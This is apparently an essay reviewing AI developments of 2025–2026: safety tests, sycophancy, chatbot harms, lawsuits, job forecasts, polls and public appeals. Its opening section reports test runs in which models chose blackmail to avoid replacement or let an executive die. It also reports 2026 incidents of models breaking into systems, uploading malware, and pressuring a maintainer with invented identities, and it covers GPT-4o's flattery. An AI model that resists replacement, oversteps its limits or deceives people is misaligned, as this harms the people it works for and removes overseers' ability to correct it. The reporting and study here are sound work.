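In May 2025 Anthropic described one such test in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of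 runs, even though the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. Anthropic called extreme acts of self-preservation "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in its earlier models, and concluded that the model posed no major new risk. Apollo Research, an outside tester, was more alarmed by an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely to that version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which further training reduced, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model.

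Headlines left out the design of the test. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented blackmail as something the model can generally do. The articles were more careful, with Axios mentioning that the emails were fictional and Fortune (2025) describing both the fictional company and the prompt to think long-term. But a reader who remembered only the 84% could easily mistake the figure for how often Claude blackmails people.

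In June Anthropic repeated the experiment with 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In scenarios adapted for particular models, the rates were only 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost always behaved harmlessly, so the threats and conflicts prompted the blackmail.

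In a more extreme version, the models could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most did. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived". It said the study as a whole had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better options.

Critics thought the caveats undermined the result. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compared such tests to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, in which enthusiastic trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argued that an elaborate story built to encourage blackmail shows that a model can produce it, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. They made a similar point about tests in which models get contradictory instructions about shutting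 down. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also that another is better, may waver between them, and nobody would call that an existential risk. Other critics suspected that the aim was publicity. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quoted Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who said Anthropic had got the "breathless coverage" it wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues are right that the rates do not predict how often models will blackmail anyone. Their objection matters less for safety, because a developer needs a model that refuses to do harm even when the situation looks like fiction. Events in 2026 supported this point. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during four security exercises, and that one of them kept stating it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public repository.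 In a separate British test, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, though he refused and the testers knew of no real-world harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the test. The company blamed the earlier behaviour mainly on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice in using tools. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour reduced it to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to perfectly after training on invented scenarios like those in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch,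 Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also found new failures, including secret changes to code and help with fraud, in simulations with models from several companies.

### Flattery and "MechaHitler"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI traced this to the update's training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The score that OpenAI uses to train its models combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

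Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update based on that trial, which was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused it. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. By then ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. This is a mild example of Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that training produces aims nobody intended, although in this case people noticed within days and could reverse it.

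On July 8, Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers posts on Elon Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* noted that Musk had promoted an improved version only days earlier. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. Its statement, reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said the problem lasted 16 hours and the underlying language model was not at fault. xAI also deleted an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional task force asked what had happened to the checks that xAI promised in May, when it blamed Grok's Holocaust denial on an "unauthorized modification".

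A day after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments, and that Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI added that Grok's new companion characters amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

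Marks and Barak worked for competitors, but anyone could check whether the system card existed, and xAI published one in August. Publishing it earlier would probably not have prevented the "MechaHitler" posts, which xAI attributed to code around the model. System cards focus on what a model can do, such as helping to make weapons, and cover less about the instructions a company gives it after release.

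### Chatbot psychosis

In May, *Rolling Stone* described people who believed they had awakened ChatGPT or that it had given them a divine mission. *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* linked the report to the GPT-4o update but noted that some of the delusions had begun before it. In August, the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical theory powerful enough to break internet security. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He gave up the idea after describing it to Google's Gemini, which said it was almost certainly false.

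Reporters called such cases chatbot psychosis, which is not a diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might produce delusions in vulnerable people. In July 2025 Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues proposed a mechanism in which a chatbot repeats and elaborates on a user's belief, the user becomes more certain, and no friend or relative is there to disagree. Nights spent with a chatbot may also be an early symptom of mania rather than its cause, since people who are becoming manic sleep little and talk a great deal. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television.

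Later clinical evidence did not settle the question. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot had told her she was not crazy, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Østergaard's group then searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. The study also had no comparison group, and other patients in the records used chatbots for company or to understand their illness.

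The largest numbers came from OpenAI. On October 27, the company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, cited a figure of more than 800 million weekly users. At 800 million, the percentages equal roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

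These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. With that many users, many would be ill or suicidal in any week even if chatbots did not exist, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is always available. OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or follow them to see whether they got worse. Rare events are also hard to measure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The estimates are better evidence of how much ChatGPT's replies matter, whatever caused the distress. OpenAI said in the same post that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%, but it set the standard and did the grading itself.

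### Teenagers and the lawsuits

Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths did more than any estimate to make chatbots a political issue. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, she alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to get him help when he spoke of suicide. Character.AI denied responsibility and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. Google said it had not built or run the app.

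In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She did not rule on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, because a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no trial resolved either that question or the one about free speech.

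Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. In its November response to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which supports part of the parents' account of how ChatGPT works but does not establish what caused his death. Also in November,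 seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides or delusions.

Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 16. Raine said ChatGPT had become "a confidant and then a suicide coach". No AI company testified. On September 29 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents restrict a teenager's use and can alert them to signs of serious distress. A month later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By making these changes, the two companies accepted that their products should treat teenagers differently, but did not admit liability. Also in October, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

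### Seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, worried about users who thought a chatbot had woken up. In an August 2025 essay he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. He thought companies could build one within two or three years using existing methods, combining fluent speech, long memory and claims about its own feelings. He expected many people to believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights. He wanted companies to avoid giving their products these traits, and called research on the welfare of AI models "both premature, and frankly dangerous".

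Anthropic was already doing that research. It had announced a model welfare programme in April and included a welfare assessment in the Claude Opus 4 system card. In August it let its largest models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly because Claude had shown what looked like distress in tests. It instructed Claude not to do this when a user might be in danger. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether its models had any moral status and described the feature as a precaution with little downside.

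Suleyman and Anthropic disagreed about which mistake to guard against, though neither claimed that current models are conscious. Suleyman feared that taking the possibility of conscious AI seriously would feed delusions and divert concern from people and animals, while Anthropic feared ignoring the interests of a system that turned out to have some. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation does little harm if it feels nothing, and its makers can do so without telling users that it has feelings. Suleyman's case is stronger against treating a model's words as evidence of consciousness. Models learn from human writing, in which people often express a fear of death, so a model could produce a plea not to be shut down whether or not it is conscious.

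### The espionage report

On November 13 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on real organisations. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. It had noticed the activity in mid-September, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic's most repeated claim, which the reference site Longterm Wiki also records, was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. It said people made only a handful of key decisions in each operation.

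Several security researchers doubted this. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, so outsiders could not check the account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers were getting so much better results from these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the hackers had relied on common, freely available tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to achieve regulatory capture. Anthropic had reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so people had to check its results.

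The percentage also depends on what is counted. Software can issue nearly all the commands in an attack while people do most of the difficult work, such as choosing the targets and building the system that directs the AI. Anthropic did not publish enough to show how much of the difficult work people did here. The 2026 incidents make a high degree of automation easier to believe, because Claude models attacked real systems for 10 to 34 hours at a time with nobody directing them, but most of those models were newer than the one the hackers used.

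## Job figures, opinion polls and public appeals

Six days after Anthropic published its blackmail test, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then 4.2%, so a rise to 10% would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Amodei and others feared that companies would stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally hand the work to AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. He suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on what AI companies earn when people use their models.

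### Replies to the forecast

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive, and accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic said Amodei had never claimed this (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). When Sam Altman was asked on a podcast whether he believed Amodei's forecast, he said "No, I don't" (Barchart, *There is going to be real pain from AI*). His chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had seen no evidence of companies replacing entry-level jobs wholesale. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, went further than Amodei and predicted that half of all white-collar jobs would be lost (Ma, 2025, *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar*). Some later articles attributed this broader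 claim to Amodei.

The executives' interests don't help much in deciding who was right. Huang sells chips to companies that don't want to frighten the public, but warning that AI can do the work of junior staff also promotes AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who doesn't sell AI, thought such forecasts underestimate how complex many office jobs are, according to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026).

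By May 2026 Altman and Amodei had softened their warnings. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" to expect more entry-level jobs to disappear by then, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, pointed out that both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. But if each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers also want ten times as much, which may be true of software but is unlikely for tax returns. In June Amodei again warned that the technology might by its nature cause lasting job losses.

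### Two ways to look for lost jobs

The strongest evidence for part of Amodei's warning comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, roughly how much AI can do or speed up their tasks, and compared employment across exposure levels and age groups. They also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so that a company cutting staff of every kind would not by itself create a gap. The abstract of the original paper reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations was stable.

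The figure was 16% by the time Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to the study in January, and 19% in the August 2026 revision, which used data through June. It compares these young workers' employment with employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. For example, if employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put employment in the exposed occupations at 89, a fall of 11%. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

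Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. To test other explanations, they excluded technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates, and the pattern remained. However, it weakened when they controlled for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap was also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

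The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the whole workforce instead. Its researchers asked whether the mix of occupations had changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and they summarise the work in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. One way to measure this change is by the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The mix had changed only slightly faster than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The researchers also did not find that unemployed people increasingly came from occupations exposed to AI.

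People often cite the two studies against each other, but they can both be right. Suppose young workers in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. If their employment fell by 19% and nothing else changed, the occupational mix would shift by less than half a percentage point, which is easy to miss in national data. The Yale researchers said their method could overlook "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house. They considered their results consistent either with harm to people starting their careers or with a weak labour market that happened to hit the same people. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, another economist's review of the early research, called claims of harm to particular groups premature.

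### The job figures in late 2026

Unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0%, lower than when Amodei made his forecast. That rate makes the labour market look stronger than it was. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month and that the rate fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Still, there was no wave of layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that employers had laid off 1% of their workers in September and that new claims for unemployment benefit were the lowest on record. Hiring was weak, which fits the payroll study, although a shrinking labour force also reduces hiring.

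Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explained that the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to bad management. The monthly numbers are erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted a record 38,579 attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

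In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment and that he expected none within a year. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

None of these figures shows unemployment heading for 10%, but Amodei's five-year window runs until May 2030. Goldman expects displacement to grow after 2027 and to come mainly in recessions, when employers have historically cut routine jobs and not brought them back. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, in the Oman Observer, reported that most economists still saw little disruption but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon.

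### What people told pollsters

The public was worried about AI well before economists were. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted on June 9–15, 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. When Pew asked 3,488 adults the same question on June 22–28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Concern had risen earlier, from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, so the forecasts, lawsuits and blackmail headlines of 2025 hardly changed the answer.

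The question covers any kind of concern, and few people were thinking of extinction. Among Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, cited in Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess*, more than 70% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

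Americans were more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, published in October 2025, covered 25 countries and reported that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Each median is the middle country's result, not the share of all people surveyed. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Australia.

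Public worry about AI did not make it a leading political issue, although "AI 2027" had predicted that it would. People can worry about AI and still rank it low, because pollsters measure the two with different questions. When pollsters ask whether AI worries people, they have already raised the subject, and respondents can say yes without weighing it against other concerns. Salience is how important people rank an issue relative to others, so they have to compare AI with prices, health care and immigration, which affect many people every week.

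Part of the gap probably exists because people see AI as a threat to other people's jobs more than to their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% were worried about their own jobs. Party politics may explain more of it. In the June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, so neither party had an obvious advantage in raising the subject. Even the AI industry's super PACs mostly ran ads on other subjects.

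### Which warnings work

In three experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes readers worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newsrooms, where spending time on one problem leaves less time for others.

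The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested which warnings appeal to people most. Warnings about jobs and children ranked highest, and warnings about extinction ranked lowest. A campaign group has a practical reason to want an accurate answer, but the test gives only relative rankings, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade many people, and even the highest-ranked might persuade few. Extinction can also attract attention that a message test would not predict, and in September 2026 a dispute over its odds caused a public uproar. Attention does not necessarily win support, so the extinction message could still be the least persuasive, but the ranking does not show that campaigners should never mention it.

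### Appeals, protests and the churches

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio responded to the danger from AI by launching LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to develop a different kind of AI that he calls Scientist AI. The system would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Developers could run it alongside an AI agent to estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. For this to work, companies would have to be willing to use it, and it would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to recognise a harmful one, which becomes harder as agents improve.

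The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people supported it, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and some employees of leading AI companies. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly on September 22, but campaign and research groups had organised it, not the UN. The call left governments to choose the prohibitions, which could include bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on building systems that copy themselves without permission. On September 24 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

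Protesters targeted individual AI companies. In June members of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office because the company had published safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model late. In September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside DeepMind. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other companies stopped too. The promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless its rivals agreed, but the company did not make it. The protests were small, and although the hunger strikes showed how strongly a few people felt, they did not show how many others agreed.

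Religious leaders had far larger audiences. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the first industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Later that month two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing autonomous machines smarter than people. A year later Leo presented an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI. He spoke mainly about work, children and dignity, which were closer than extinction to the worries people expressed in the polls.

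### The superintelligence statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, former national security adviser Susan Rice, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, who had told Axios in May that AI job losses would be a major issue in the 2028 election. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Signatures grew from several hundred at the launch to more than 100,000.

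The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute needed such a result because its statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban. But most respondents had probably not thought much about superhuman AI before, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept when the question omits the drawbacks of waiting. The poll is reasonable evidence that Americans are cautious, but much weaker evidence that they would support the inspections and limits on computing that a ban would require.

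Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone could prove that a superintelligence was safe without building one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, responded to the general charge of extremism by saying that the statement only calls for adequate safety measures before companies build something that could cause human extinction. Governments make similar demands of drug companies, which can, however, test a medicine on a few volunteers first.

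People who disagree about nearly everything else signed the same demand, which makes it harder to dismiss the fear of superintelligence as the concern of one political camp or a marketing trick by AI companies. The signatures don't show how many experts agree, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign. Surveys are a better measure of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, although most of the researchers invited did not respond. Signatures also don't show that a demand will succeed. More than 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused.
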